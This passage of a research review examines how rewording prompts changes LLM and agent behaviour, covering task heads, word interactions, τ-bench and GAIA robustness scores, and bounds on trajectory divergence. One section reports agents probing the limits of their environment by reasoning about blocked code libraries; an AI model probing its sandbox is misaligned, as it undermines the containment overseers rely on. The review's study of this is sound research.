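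The same pattern appeared in a task with lists of numbers. The examples [2, 5] → 2 and [3, 4] → 4 show that the model should pick the even number, and accuracy with them was 94%. Changing the second example to [4, 3] → 4 made the rule "pick the first number" fit the examples equally well, and accuracy fell to 0%.

The ambiguous examples change the task, as the second plan did in the subscription example, so these are not failures on a rewording. But the experiments suggest how an ordinary rewording could cause a wrong answer. "End my plan" might activate heads associated with price tiers and weaken those associated with cancellation, even though a person would understand the request.

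### Two-step questions and code

Yang and colleagues come closest to studying longer work with a set of two-step questions and a coding test. The two-step questions asked for the capital of the country where a landmark or park is, or for the chief executive of the company that makes a product. They identified the heads for each step separately, such as "country" heads and "capital" heads, and strengthened both sets, which recovered 12–50% of performance. The model carried out both steps within a single answer, so these questions are much simpler than an agent's task.

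In the 164-problem coding test, they strengthened heads whose output translated to "Python" while the model completed a JavaScript function. Strengthening the heads moderately made the model switch to Python 90% of the time. Strengthening them slightly had no effect, and strengthening them a great deal made the model repeat the word "Python". The signal can therefore influence outputs much longer than a single word. But choosing a programming language is simple, and the test did not measure whether rewording a problem made the code worse. In one published example, the model wrote the Python code as comments inside a JavaScript function, so it could not have run as a Python program.

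### How combinations of words affect the answer

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, divide the log-odds of the correct answer into contributions from combinations of words. They hide different sets of words in the question and its options, and calculate the log-odds each time. The contribution of a set of words *S*, called its interaction, is

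*I*(*S*) = Σ (−1)^(|*S*| − |*S′*|) *v*(*S′*)

where the sum covers every subset *S′* of *S*, |*S*| is the number of words in *S*, and *v*(*S′*) is the log-odds when only the words in *S′* remain visible. For two words, this is the log-odds with both visible, minus the log-odds with each one alone, plus the log-odds with neither.

Suppose the log-odds of stopping the charge are 1.5 when the model receives both "end" and "plan". They are 0.2 with "end" alone, −1.2 with "plan" alone and −1.0 with neither. The interaction is

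1.5 − 0.2 − (−1.2) + (−1.0) = 1.5

The two words together therefore raise the log-odds by 1.5 more than their separate effects would.

The interactions for all sets of words, plus the value when every word is hidden, add up to the model's log-odds. This equality follows from the formula and would hold for any function of the words, although Qin and colleagues present it as evidence that interactions reflect the model's reasoning. Their finding that a few per cent of the interactions closely reproduce the output is more informative.

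The question and options stayed the same while details of the surrounding template changed, mostly letter case and separators. In a question about which animal does not lay eggs, changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" changed the model's answer from dogs, which is correct, to chickens. The interaction between "lay" and "eggs" fell only from 0.62 to 0.61, but the interaction among "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06.

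When an answer changed, about half of the important interactions reversed sign. Many were unstable even when the answer stayed the same. In the example cases, 60–80% changed sign or changed in size by more than a factor of two. The answer can stay the same despite this because opposing changes cancel out, or because the total remains far from a tie.

To compare 50 open models, Qin and colleagues averaged the relative change in important interactions. Their score runs from 0 to 2, and the models ranged from 1.27 (Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct) to 1.75 (Mistral-7B-v0.3). These values look high partly because any change of sign counts as 2, even if the interaction ends up only slightly below zero. Four factors went with lower sensitivity:

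- **Fine-tuning on instructions.** Almost all instruction-tuned or chat models were steadier than the base models from which developers had made them.
- **Size.** Larger models were steadier than smaller ones in the same series.
- **Dense design.** Dense models use all their parameters for every token. They were generally steadier than mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of them, even when the number of active parameters was similar.
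- **Solved examples in the prompt.** For most models, the first example made the largest difference.

The effect of size is less clear than this list suggests. Zhuo and colleagues found similar sensitivity in Qwen1.5 models of very different sizes, although they measured changes in correctness rather than in interactions.

All four factors mainly stabilised interactions among a few words, and interactions among many words remained the most sensitive. This may be partly due to arithmetic, because an interaction between two words combines four values of the log-odds, while one among eight words combines 256. If every value carried independent noise of the same size, the eight-word interaction would have eight times as much noise as the two-word one. Qin and colleagues report the same overall pattern for paraphrases and reordered instructions on Dolly-15k, a collection of open-ended requests,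 so their conclusions do not rest only on formatting changes.

### Do these explanations compete?

These studies mostly describe the same calculation at different levels. Liu and Chu measure how far a change of prompt moves the hidden state and how much that could affect the output. Yang and colleagues identify components that help produce the change, while Qin and colleagues measure which combinations of words then gain or lose influence. Whether the final answer changes depends on how close the leading answers were to a tie.

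All of these descriptions could apply to the same rewording. "End my plan" might activate the cancellation heads less strongly and so shift the hidden state. The words "end" and "plan" might then contribute less to the log-odds of stopping the charge, and the answer would change if those log-odds were already close to zero. None of the papers traced a rewording through all these stages, so this sequence is a hypothesis.

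Research on solved examples gives this explanation some support. Zhuo and colleagues and Qin and colleagues both found that examples reduce sensitivity, and that the first example usually reduces it most. Yang and colleagues found that adding examples activates more lexical task heads and strengthens their output. Fine-tuning gives similar support, because it reduces sensitivity and, for most tasks, the fine-tuned models had more lexical task heads than the base models.

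Liu and Chu report that prompts with the same meaning move apart, while Yang and colleagues find a common task signal. Both findings can be true because hidden states represent phrasing and the expected form of the reply as well as the task. Two hidden states can therefore be far apart overall and still have one component in common.

The accounts would conflict only if each were meant to explain every case. A weak task signal best explains errors where the model does the wrong task, such as naming a country instead of a company. It less obviously explains a changed answer on a multiple-choice test where the task in every template is to pick an option. Yang and colleagues accept that their mechanism is only part of the explanation.

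McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argue in *Embers of Autoregression* that training models to predict the next word makes them better at common tasks and likely text, even when probability should not matter. For example, GPT-4 reversed a list of words correctly 97% of the time when the result was a likely sentence, and 53% when it was an unlikely one. They include sensitivity to wording among the effects of this training. Training could therefore make unusual phrasings harder for a model, but this explanation does not cover which parts of the model are responsible.

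### What the experiments cover

The table lists the models and prompts behind the main findings. For *ProSA*, it covers only the comparison with confidence.

| Study | Models | Tasks | Changes to the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhuo and colleagues | 3 open models, 7 to 20 billion parameters | CommonsenseQA | 12 templates, some with roles or emotional appeals |
| Liu and Chu | 11 open models, up to 4 billion parameters | Four multiple-choice tests; Alpaca instructions | Templates, synonyms, changed token order, typing and formatting errors, paraphrases |
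| Yang and colleagues | 13 open models, 4 to 70 billion parameters | 17 simple tasks, 3 two-step tasks, Python and JavaScript | Instructions or examples, and different wordings of the instructions |
| Qin and colleagues | 50 open models, up to 72 billion parameters | ARC and MMLU; Dolly-15k | Mostly letter case and separators; paraphrases and reordered instructions on Dolly-15k |

None of these studies ran a model in an agent loop in its main experiments. The models they studied are also far smaller and older than the ones behind today's leading agents. Outside researchers generally can't inspect the internal activity of those newer models.

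Near ties should still occur in agents, because choosing a tool is also a choice between continuations. If an agent gives almost equal probability to opening the account and searching the help pages, a small change in wording could switch its first action. It is less certain that lexical task heads would work the same way in agents. Yang and colleagues mostly used prompts of a sentence or two with a single task, whereas an agent's much longer prompt may name many other tasks, which could interfere with the customer's request. Patching the same heads inside a working agent would test this. However, a patch at one step would not show how the rewording affects the steps after it, and Liu and Chu leave analyzing multi-step generation to future work.

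## How much does rewording change what agents achieve?

A rewording may change an agent's first action without changing whether the agent completes its task. Rabanser and colleagues measured whether agents completed their tasks, using 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic that ranged from Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) to Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash (April and May 2026). Most of the leading models lost little accuracy under rewording on customer-service tasks, but several models lost much more on open-ended research questions.

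### The two sets of tasks

The customer-service tasks come from τ-bench, which simulates an airline's help desk. A separate language model plays the customer, and the agent can look up records, change bookings and issue refunds. The agent passes only if the database ends up in the expected state.

The research questions come from GAIA, a set of 165 tasks that people find fairly easy but that take an agent from one step to more than six. The agent can browse the web, run code and open files. It then gives a short answer, which must match the reference answer exactly, apart from some formatting differences.

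The airline part of τ-bench originally had 50 tasks, but Rabanser and colleagues used only 26. Cuadron and colleagues had found errors in the other 24 the year before, including wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. A wrong answer key can hide sensitivity to wording, because an agent that acts correctly fails under every wording. An ambiguous instruction can show sensitivity where there is none. For example, suppose a customer with two bookings asks to change "my flight", and the key accepts only a change to the earlier one. A rewording that leads the agent to change the later booking turns a pass into a fail, although both readings are reasonable.

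With 26 tasks left, each one is worth almost 4 percentage points of accuracy. A GAIA task is worth 0.6 points.

### How the researchers reworded the tasks

GPT-4o wrote five new versions of each task. It was instructed to imitate the way people really type, with abbreviations, lower-case letters, sentence fragments and small typing errors, while keeping all the original information. In τ-bench, the simulated customer also used a matching style for the rest of the conversation.

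These versions therefore mix rewording with formatting changes and damaged words. Damaged words did more harm than paraphrasing in Brittlebench, so some of the losses in the Princeton study may come from typing errors rather than rewording.

Some rewordings also changed the task. One sample question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. One rewording says that the tower is in France and asks about Paris, so the agent no longer has to work out the city. In a sample airline request, the customer has three checked bags, but one rewording mentions only three bags "with me", which could mean hand luggage. The airline example comes from a different setting from the one behind the main results. The only filters that Rabanser and colleagues describe remove stray formatting and versions shorter than ten characters, so they would not catch a change of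 meaning.

### What the measure can hide

Rabanser and colleagues define prompt robustness, *R*, as accuracy on the rewordings divided by accuracy on the original wording, capped at 1. Suppose an agent solves 16 of the 26 airline tasks. After a rewording, it fails four of those but solves four of the ten it had failed. Its accuracy is still 16 out of 26, so it gets a perfect score of 1, even though the result changed on eight tasks.

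Differences between rewordings can also cancel out in the average. If an agent scores 70% on the original wording and 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% on five rewordings, the average is 70% and *R* is again 1. The standard deviation across the five rewordings is about 14 points, which would count as high sensitivity in a single-answer test, so the Princeton scores cannot be compared with the standard deviations that Hua and colleagues report.

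The upper limit of 1 can also make an agent look more sensitive than it is. Even if wording had no effect, chance would push accuracy on the rewordings slightly above accuracy on the original in some tests and slightly below it in others. Because the formula counts every rise as 1, the falls would pull the average score below 1.

A ratio also penalises weak agents more heavily for the same loss. A 5-point drop gives a score of 0.93 to an agent that starts at 70% and 0.75 to one that starts at 20%.

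### Results for individual models

Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's companion website, publishes results for individual agents. The table's τ-bench figures come from its entries *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, original)*. "Clean" refers to the 26 verified tasks, and "xhigh" is a setting that makes the model reason longer. The xhigh results come from an earlier round with 13 agents. The GAIA figures come from the tracker's *Agent* entry for GPT-5.5 and its *Benchmark* entry for GAIA.

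| Agent | Tasks | Original accuracy | Prompt robustness | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | τ-bench, 26 tasks | 79.5% | 1.00 | none |
| GPT-5.2 | τ-bench, 26 tasks | 60.3% | 0.87 | 7.7 |
| GPT-5.2 (xhigh) | τ-bench, 26 tasks | 67.7% | 0.89 | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.2 (xhigh) | τ-bench, all 50 tasks | 51.6% | 0.84 | 8.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | GAIA | 62.8% | at least 0.83 | at most 10 |
| Top-ranked agent, model not named | GAIA | 68.5% | about 0.76 | about 16 |

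The two GAIA values for prompt robustness are calculated from other scores. The tracker's overall robustness score is the average of three scores, for rewording (prompt robustness), tool faults and changes to data formats. GPT-5.5 averages 0.95 on GAIA, and no score can exceed 1, so its prompt robustness must be at least 0.83. The top-ranked agent averages 0.91, with 0.99 for tool faults and 0.98 for data formats, so its prompt robustness is about 0.76. It has the highest overall reliability on the GAIA leaderboard, but it lost about a quarter of its accuracy when the questions were reworded.

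GPT-5.2 scored lower on τ-bench when the tasks were reworded, but the loss comes from very few runs. The published figures fit three runs per task rather than the five that Rabanser and colleagues describe. That would mean 47 successes in 78 runs on the original wording and 41 in 78 on the rewordings, which gives accuracies of 60.3% and 52.6% and a ratio of 0.872, exactly as published. The loss would then be six runs, equivalent to two tasks. GPT-5.2's consistency score also implies that it succeeded on some runs and failed on others in six of the 26 tasks when the wording stayed the same, so chance could account for part of the loss.

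When Rabanser and colleagues removed the faulty tasks, prompt robustness in the xhigh results rose from 0.84 to 0.89, but the accuracy lost to rewording barely changed. Robustness rose mostly because the starting accuracy was higher, which made a similar loss a smaller share of it. Across all agents, they found that removing these tasks did not reliably improve robustness.

Princeton University's *Robustness on GAIA*, a longer list of GAIA results, covers 12 agents without naming their models. It probably predates the final study, since none of its accuracy figures matches GPT-5.5's. Prompt robustness ranges from 0.60 to 0.94. The five agents with accuracy above 40% all score at least 0.87, while six of the seven weaker ones score 0.84 or less. The two groups' average losses are much closer in percentage points, at about 6 and 7. The weaker agents therefore look much more sensitive to wording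 partly because prompt robustness is a ratio.

The 12 agents lost between 3 and 14 percentage points, with a median of about 6. In the multiple-choice tests that Romanou and colleagues used, paraphrasing lowered most models' scores by about a point or less, while the most harmful kind of damage to words lowered scores by between 6.5 and 9.4 points. Since the Princeton rewordings include typing errors, the agents' losses are not clearly larger than those in single-answer tests. The models, tasks and rewordings all differ, so this comparison can't settle whether agents are more sensitive to wording, but the GAIA results alone don't show that they are unusually sensitive.

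### Why rewording does more harm on GAIA

Rabanser and colleagues attribute the difference to how many courses of action are open to the agent. In τ-bench, only a few sequences of tool calls make sense, so an agent that slightly misreads a request may still take the right steps. In GAIA, the same misreading may lead the agent to run a different web search, and every later step then builds on the results.

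This is plausible, but they report no test of it. Such a test would have to change how much freedom the agent has while keeping the tasks and the model the same. Their comparison is between two benchmarks that differ in several other ways, and at least three of these could also explain the result:

- **Grading.** GAIA requires an exact match with the reference answer. If a casual rewording leads the agent to write "about 2 million" instead of the precise figure, it may fail even though it found the right source. τ-bench checks only the database.
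- **Clarification.** A τ-bench agent can ask the simulated customer what a message means. A GAIA agent has only the question and any attached files.
- **Scaffold.** The two benchmarks used different scaffolds, and each used only one. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that other scaffolds could give quite different results.

Because of this difference in grading, the scoring method could also explain some agents' sensitivity to wording. Regrading the GAIA answers by meaning, as Hua and colleagues did for single-answer tests, would show how much of the loss from rewording remains.

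GAIA's difficulty levels could provide another check. If an early misreading does more damage over a longer search, rewording should do the most harm on the hardest tasks, which take the most steps. Rabanser and colleagues write in their main text that robustness has no systematic relationship with difficulty, but in the caption to their breakdown by difficulty they make an exception for prompt robustness, without saying how it varies. Their written results therefore neither support nor contradict this explanation.

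### Rewording compared with tool faults

Tool faults, such as timeouts and server errors, did little harm to most agents. Princeton University's *Key Findings* calls it counterintuitive that models can cope with real technical failures but not with superficial changes in wording.

The two tests were not equally severe, however. The testing program selected 20% of tool calls for a fault. According to the published pseudocode, it then gave each of these calls up to three chances to recover, with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%, before it passed an error to the agent. The probability that all three fail is

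0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.105

so the agent would receive an error on only 0.2 × 0.105, or about 2%, of its calls. In a task with ten calls, about four runs in five would contain no error for the agent to handle. In the rewording test, every run used a changed instruction. The high scores for tool faults may therefore reflect a mild test as much as a robust agent.

The test of data formats is more informative. In τ-bench, it renamed fields and changed how the tools wrote dates and times. In GAIA, it also altered the question. One example puts "Paris" in lower case, writes out a date in words, and adds "Please" and "Thank you". The top-ranked GAIA agent scored 0.98 on this test and about 0.76 on rewording, so letter case and date formats affected it much less than the informal rewordings did.

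In single-answer tests, formatting changes produced the largest swings, though many of those swings came from rigid scoring. If single-answer tests and agents shared one cause of sensitivity to wording, the same kinds of change should do the most harm in both. The agent result is only weak evidence against a shared cause, because it comes from one agent and the two sets of changes may not have been equally strong.

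Rabanser and colleagues also tested each kind of disturbance separately, but a real user may send an oddly worded request while a tool is failing. *ReliabilityBench* (2026), another benchmark for agents, describes reliability as a surface *R*(*k*, ε, λ), which combines consistency over repeated runs, robustness to changed inputs and tolerance of faults. It combines the three because an agent may do well on one and badly on another.

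### When the agent has no set task

Rewording can also change what an agent does when its task has no correct answer. Staff in public services may give an agent only a vague instruction, such as "see where we stand." In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) gave agents built on ten models a folder of records from one of four imaginary public services, such as a college compiling its course catalogue. The agents could read and write files and run code for up to 50 turns. Their prompts were just as vague, for example "Do what you want."

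In a separate test, the researchers reworded two of these prompts for the two smallest models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. One rewording of "Do what you want." was "It is entirely up to you what you do." They ran each rewording ten times per scenario, for 320 runs in total.

In the college scenario, Qwen said it needed an instruction in 60% of runs with the original prompt, 0% with one rewording, and 100% with the other. If the true rate had stayed at 60%, the chance of getting none in ten runs would be about 1 in 10,000, and of getting ten in ten about 1 in 165. Sampling error alone is therefore unlikely to explain the differences, although this is one of the most extreme results among many comparisons.

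Other behaviour changed less. The wording had more effect on how often each model acted than on what kind of work it did. The share of runs in which Llama produced a file or set itself a task ranged from 30% to 100%. For Qwen, it was 30% or lower in 15 of the 16 combinations of scenario and rewording. Under every rewording, Llama wrote only generic files with no useful content, and any files that Qwen wrote agreed with the records.

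Kozachek and Srivastava also counted attempts to test the limits of the environment, which mostly consisted of reasoning about blocked code libraries. In an almost empty folder, rewording reduced one model's attempts from about three per run to nearly zero. In a scenario about a city budget, it raised Llama's attempts from 0.13 to between 0.6 and 1.0. A safety test that used only one wording could therefore greatly overestimate or underestimate this behaviour.

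An average over many models can hide such changes. The researchers also tried a prompt that pointed to the records and asked the agent to "see what needs doing". Unlike the rewordings, this changed the meaning of the instruction. Yet across nine models, the share of runs with each type of outcome moved by no more than 2 percentage points, and the share in which the agent said it needed an instruction fell from 34% to 32%.

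These results measure behaviour rather than success, so they can't be combined with the Princeton scores. An agent that asks for an instruction after being told to do what it wants has not failed. Results for individual models can also change a lot when the wording stays the same. When Kozachek and Srivastava repeated the original prompt in the city-budget scenario, Llama's rate of producing something rose from 53% to 100%, as large a change as any that rewording had caused there.

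## Can small effects at each step add up to agent failures?

A rewording that lowers accuracy by one percentage point hardly matters to someone who asks a single question, but an agent makes many choices in a row. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and the rewording lowers this to 98%. If a single mistake is enough to fail the task, the agent's chance of completing 50 steps falls from 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, to 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%.

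Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give a general formula for this effect. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, the number of steps that an agent can complete with success rate *s* is

*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*

For a success rate of 50%, *H* falls from about 69 steps to 34 when *p* falls from 0.99 to 0.98, so the rewording halves the length of task the agent can handle. The formula assumes that the chance of success is the same at every step and that the agent never corrects a mistake. Sinha and colleagues use it only as an illustration, and in their own experiments the chance of success was not the same at every step.

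### A ceiling on how far trajectories can diverge

A more general version of the argument compares what two agents do, whether or not it is a mistake. Total variation distance measures how much two probability distributions differ:

TV(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σ |*P*(*a*) − *Q*(*a*)|

where the sum covers every possible action *a*. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common. Suppose an agent that receives "cancel my subscription" opens the account with a probability of 60% and searches the help pages with a probability of 40%. With "end my plan", the probabilities are 58% and 42%. The distance is then ½ × (0.02 + 0.02) = 0.02.

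Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?*, prove a bound for whole trajectories. It applies to two agents that start from the same state in the same environment. If their action probabilities at step *t* differ by at most ε*ₜ* whenever their histories so far are identical, then over *K* steps

TV(trajectories) ≤ 1 − (1 − ε₁)(1 − ε₂) … (1 − ε*ₖ*)

In the proof, the two agents run side by side, with their random choices matched so that they take the same action as often as possible. At step *t*, they agree with probability at least 1 − ε*ₜ*. As long as they agree, the environment can return the same result to both, so the next step starts from the same history. Multiplying these probabilities gives a lower bound on the chance that the two runs agree throughout.

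If ε is 0.02 at each of 50 steps, the bound is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%, compared with 2% for a single step.

The 64-point figure is an upper limit on how much the trajectories can diverge, not a failure rate. The true divergence may be far smaller, because ε is itself only an upper limit and the agent may face few near ties. Trajectories can also differ and still succeed, for example when one agent searches the help pages before it cancels the subscription and the other cancels it straight away. The agents' success rates can't differ by more than the trajectories do, so the loss in success rate is at most 64 points and could be zero.

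The bound also gives the minimum effect needed to produce a given loss. The top-ranked GAIA agent in the Princeton results lost about 16 points when its questions were reworded. If its runs took ten steps, the bound implies that rewording changed its action probabilities by at least 1.7 points at some step. Small effects at each step could therefore explain a large loss, although the bound doesn't show that they caused it.

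Wang, Luo and colleagues prove the result for context compression, which deletes part of an agent's earlier reasoning to save computation. Applying it to two wordings of an instruction is an inference. It works if each wording is treated as a fixed part of the agent, so that the histories contain only actions and results, and if the environment is the same for both. The Princeton τ-bench test does not meet the second condition, because the simulated customer's style changed along with the instruction.

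### Disturbances that act once and disturbances that persist

Suppose a scaffold showed the customer's message to the model only once and then replaced it with a standard summary. If the wording affected only the first action, ε would be 0.02 at that step and zero afterwards, and the ceiling would stay at 2% for the whole run. In most agents, however, the instruction stays in the context and can affect every choice, so the ceiling rises with each step.

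Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, measured a similar contrast using false information instead of rewordings. They arranged agents in six kinds of team, such as a sequence, a debate and a vote. The agents used Qwen models to answer HotpotQA questions, which require facts from several Wikipedia articles. A factual error in the agents' shared input lowered accuracy by an average of 16 to 27 points, depending on the model. An error given to only one agent lowered it by about 2 to 4 points.

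These figures show that how widely a disturbance spreads matters, but they can't be applied to rewording because they compare many agents with one agent, not many steps with one step. A shared error may also leave the whole team without the correct fact, whereas a rewording such as "end my plan" still contains the customer's request.

Yu and colleagues also measured whether agents magnified or corrected the errors. Their method, REPA, uses a judge model to compare each agent's input and output in a normal run with those in a disturbed run. For one type of error passing through a chain of three agents, the calculation reduces to

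*y* = *m*₃ × *m*₂ × *m*₁ × *z*

where *z* is the difference in the first agent's input, *y* is the difference in the final output, and each *m* is the factor by which an agent multiplies the difference. If every factor is 0.8, the difference shrinks by about half. If every factor is 1.2, it grows by about 73%. The full method replaces these factors with matrices, because one type of error can lead to another, and it adds up all the routes through a team.

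REPA ranked conditions well by how strongly errors spread. Its predictions had rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.85 with the measured results, against 0.36 to 0.58 for the best method that ignored the steps in between. It was only slightly better at predicting the size of the differences, with an average error of 0.22 to 0.24 against 0.25 to 0.26. The judge received information about which error the researchers had inserted, with an instruction not to use it as evidence.

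REPA shows that the effects of inserted errors on single calls can predict their effects on the whole system, at least in teams of Qwen models that answer questions without tools. The shared-cause account needs a similar result for the effects of rewording on agents.

An early mistake can also make later mistakes more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each. In every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake by turn 15 in more than half of its runs.

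Sinha and colleagues then replaced the models' earlier answers with sets that contained a chosen share of errors. The more errors these sets contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. This happened even in models with more than 200 billion parameters, which were almost perfect when the earlier answers were all correct. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning. It disappeared when Qwen3 models reasoned before each answer, even if all their earlier answers were wrong, so it may matter less for agents that reason before they act.

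*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that inserting blocks of text into the context impaired the model's ability to maintain a counter, which it had to update at every step, far more than it impaired the work within each step. An agent may therefore handle each action well and still lose track of information it has to carry from step to step.

### What makes differences fade

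A simple model shows how much recovery can matter. Suppose an agent on the right track leaves it with probability *d* at each step, and an agent off the track returns with probability *r*. After many steps, the share of runs off the track settles at

*d* / (*d* + *r*)

Suppose a rewording raises *d*, the chance that the agent goes off track at each step, from 1% to 2%. If the agent never recovers, the share of runs off track after 50 steps rises from 39% to 64%. If it has a 20% chance of recovering at each step, the share rises from about 5% to 9%. The rewording has the same effect at each step in both cases, as the mixed account would predict, but the chance of recovery determines how many more runs are off track after 50 steps.

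One way agents recover is by reading error messages. Wang, Luo and colleagues stopped an agent just after it had received an error message, then let it continue with the message either visible or hidden. The agent went straight to editing the file in all nine trials with the message visible, but in all nine with it hidden, it ran another command and received the same error. Hiding the message added a step, but the repeated error gave the agent the missing information.

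An agent's surroundings can also make its earlier reasoning less important. In another test, Wang, Luo and colleagues deleted the agent's reasoning after the agent had saved the relevant code to disk. The agent's score stayed at 0.759, although it produced more than twice as much new reasoning. Wording may lose its influence in the same way. Once the account page shows a single subscription, an agent is likely to cancel it whether the customer wrote "subscription" or "plan". If the wording affected only the first five of 50 steps, with ε at 0.02, the ceiling on divergence would be about 10% instead of 64%.

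Saved information can preserve mistakes too. *When Errors Become Memories* (2026) found that errors in language models with long-term memory could persist for several turns. This persistence usually came more from what the model wrote to memory than from how an error affected later questions. Repairing both nearly eliminated the remaining effect.

Retries help most when attempts fail independently. Suppose a rewording raises the chance of calling a tool by the wrong name from 10% to 20%. With three independent attempts, the chance that all of them fail rises only from 0.1% to 0.8%. But the wording stays in the context at every attempt and may lead the agent to the same wrong name each time. Retries should therefore work better against a temporary fault, such as a timeout, than against an effect of wording.

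Differences also shrink when several routes lead to the same goal. The bound counts two trajectories as different from the moment they separate, even if both end up cancelling the same subscription. Rabanser and colleagues explain the larger losses on GAIA by the opposite case, in which trajectories may never converge after they separate.

An agent's trajectory can change greatly without the agent becoming less successful. When Wang, Luo and colleagues randomly deleted 10% of an agent's reasoning on a set of 80 tasks, the total text the model had to read fell by 61%. Deleting 20% reduced it by only 44%. They call such disproportionate effects trajectory amplification. Yet the average score rose from 62.7 to about 67.6 in both cases. Some of these changes may be due to chance, because the agent ran at temperature 1 and the comparison does not include repeated runs of the unmodified agent.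 The theorem can't be used to rule this out or confirm it, since it only limits how large the divergence can be.

Agents do not always correct an error when they have the chance. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used Claude to analyse 95 failed runs, mostly from two systems in which several agents work together. The error that led to the failure typically occurred 18% of the way through a run. In 68 of the runs, evidence that contradicted the error appeared before the end, but agents acted on it in only seven. Agents or their scaffolds responded to signs of trouble in 34 runs but never removed the error completely. They usually changed the next action without correcting the false belief behind it.

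We can't tell from these figures how often agents recover, because the sample leaves out every run in which an agent corrected its mistake and succeeded. In some of the failed runs, the agents repaired one serious error before a different one caused the failure. People have not yet checked Claude's annotations, but in 59% of the runs with an earlier human label for where the error began, Claude placed it within one step of that label.

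In a fifth of the runs from one system, the error began when a manager agent gave the other agents a garbled or different version of the task. This does not count as wording sensitivity, because the meaning of the task changed. But it shows how one bad rewrite inside an agent system can have a lasting effect, since every later agent works from the rewritten task.

### Rewordings followed step by step

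In *AgentDiff*, Zhang and Guo (2026) looked for the effects of rewording in both the final answers and the steps that led to them. They tested ten models from seven families on GSM8K, MATH (competition mathematics) and HotpotQA, covering 68 combinations of model, benchmark and scaffold.

Each question had two rewordings, a full paraphrase and a version with a few synonyms, and three presentation changes, a new sentence order, a new layout and an added irrelevant sentence. Zhang and Guo counted how often the final answer differed from the answer to the original question, whether or not either answer was correct. They then matched the rewordings with the presentation changes so that similar amounts of text had changed in each group.

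Rewordings changed the answer 19.7 percentage points more often than presentation changes did, and they changed it more often in 64 of the 68 combinations. Outside the Qwen family, the gap was 11.1 points.

The lower figure is a better guide to models in general. Two Qwen models account for 20 of the 68 combinations, and their gap must average about 40 points to produce the overall result. A small Qwen model also wrote the rewordings, and another Qwen model checked that they kept the same answer. A weak model can accidentally change a question's meaning when rewording it, which is much less likely when only the layout changes, so some of the gap may come from altered questions.

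The judging adds more uncertainty. When a second judge, a model from another family, reviewed 1,486 of the first judge's decisions, the two agreed only moderately (kappa 0.50). By the second judge's decisions, the gap was positive in just 20 of 36 combinations. Zhang and Guo do not report reruns of identical prompts, but run-to-run variation should affect both groups about equally, so it should largely cancel out of the gap.

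The result reverses the usual pattern in single-answer tests, where formatting changes have larger effects than paraphrases. The difference between agents and single-answer tests may not explain the reversal, because about half of the combinations were single-answer tests. These used chain-of-thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning and then answers. The others used ReAct, a scaffold in which the model alternates between reasoning, actions and their results.

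The only direct comparison of the two is one term in a regression. The estimated gap between the effects of rewordings and presentation changes is 1.25 points lower for ReAct, with a standard error of 2.7 points, so the true difference could be several points in either direction. Even a precise estimate would not show whether ReAct makes models more sensitive to wording, because the gap would stay the same if ReAct increased both effects equally.

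Some of the published figures are also hard to reconcile. At most four of the 68 combinations can have a gap of zero or less, yet a further analysis of 28 combinations from the original models includes 14 with such a gap. The regression can't predict a gap above about 13 points, but the reported average is 19.7, and the predictions of a regression of this kind must have the same average as its data. These analyses may therefore use different versions of the results.

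Zhang and Guo's evidence of accumulation comes from Qwen2.5-14B, a model they had kept out of the main study. Rewordings left its first action unchanged, but its reasoning drifted from the second step onwards. The reasoning's similarity to the original was lower after rewordings than after presentation changes, by 0.056 at step 2, 0.093 at step 3 and 0.088 at step 4. Part of this gap may be a difference in vocabulary, because models tend to repeat the words of a question in their reasoning.

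The drift spread little after two runs first differed, with rewordings affecting an average of 0.17 more steps than presentation changes, or about one extra step in every six runs. It also had little effect on the answers, where the average gap between rewordings and presentation changes was only about 1 point on this model. In the main study, the number of affected steps rose by 0.38 on GSM8K, barely changed on MATH and fell by 0.17 on HotpotQA, and only the GSM8K result was statistically significant. *AgentDiff* therefore gives some evidence that rewording changes the course of a model's reasoning, but very little that these changes build up into failures.

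### Long reasoning before a single answer

Small effects can also add up when a model reasons before giving a single answer, because it makes a long series of choices. The same bound applies if each token counts as an action. Over 10,000 tokens, a difference of 0.0001 in the probabilities at each token gives a ceiling of about 63%, almost the same as 50 agent steps with a difference of 0.02.

Long reasoning can nevertheless be very reliable. Sinha and colleagues measured how many numbers a model could look up and add in a single reply while getting the total right at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even the largest models they tested managed no more than six. With reasoning, Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176. If GPT-5's mistakes were independent and it never corrected them, it would have made about one mistake in every 10,000 steps.

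A single-answer test with long reasoning is therefore a middle case, with many steps like an agent's task but no environment that responds to them. If the model takes "end my plan" as a request for a cheaper price tier, it can reconsider using only the original prompt and its own writing, whereas an agent can also check the account. But an agent that has already issued a refund may be unable to take it back, while a model can abandon a mistaken line of reasoning without having to undo anything.

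Comparing immediate answers with agents mixes the effect of extra steps with the effect of an environment. Separating the two requires a third group that reasons at length but does not act. Zhang and Guo ran all three versions on Qwen2.5-14B, but they used the immediate answers only for exploration and combined the chain-of-thought and ReAct results in their main test.

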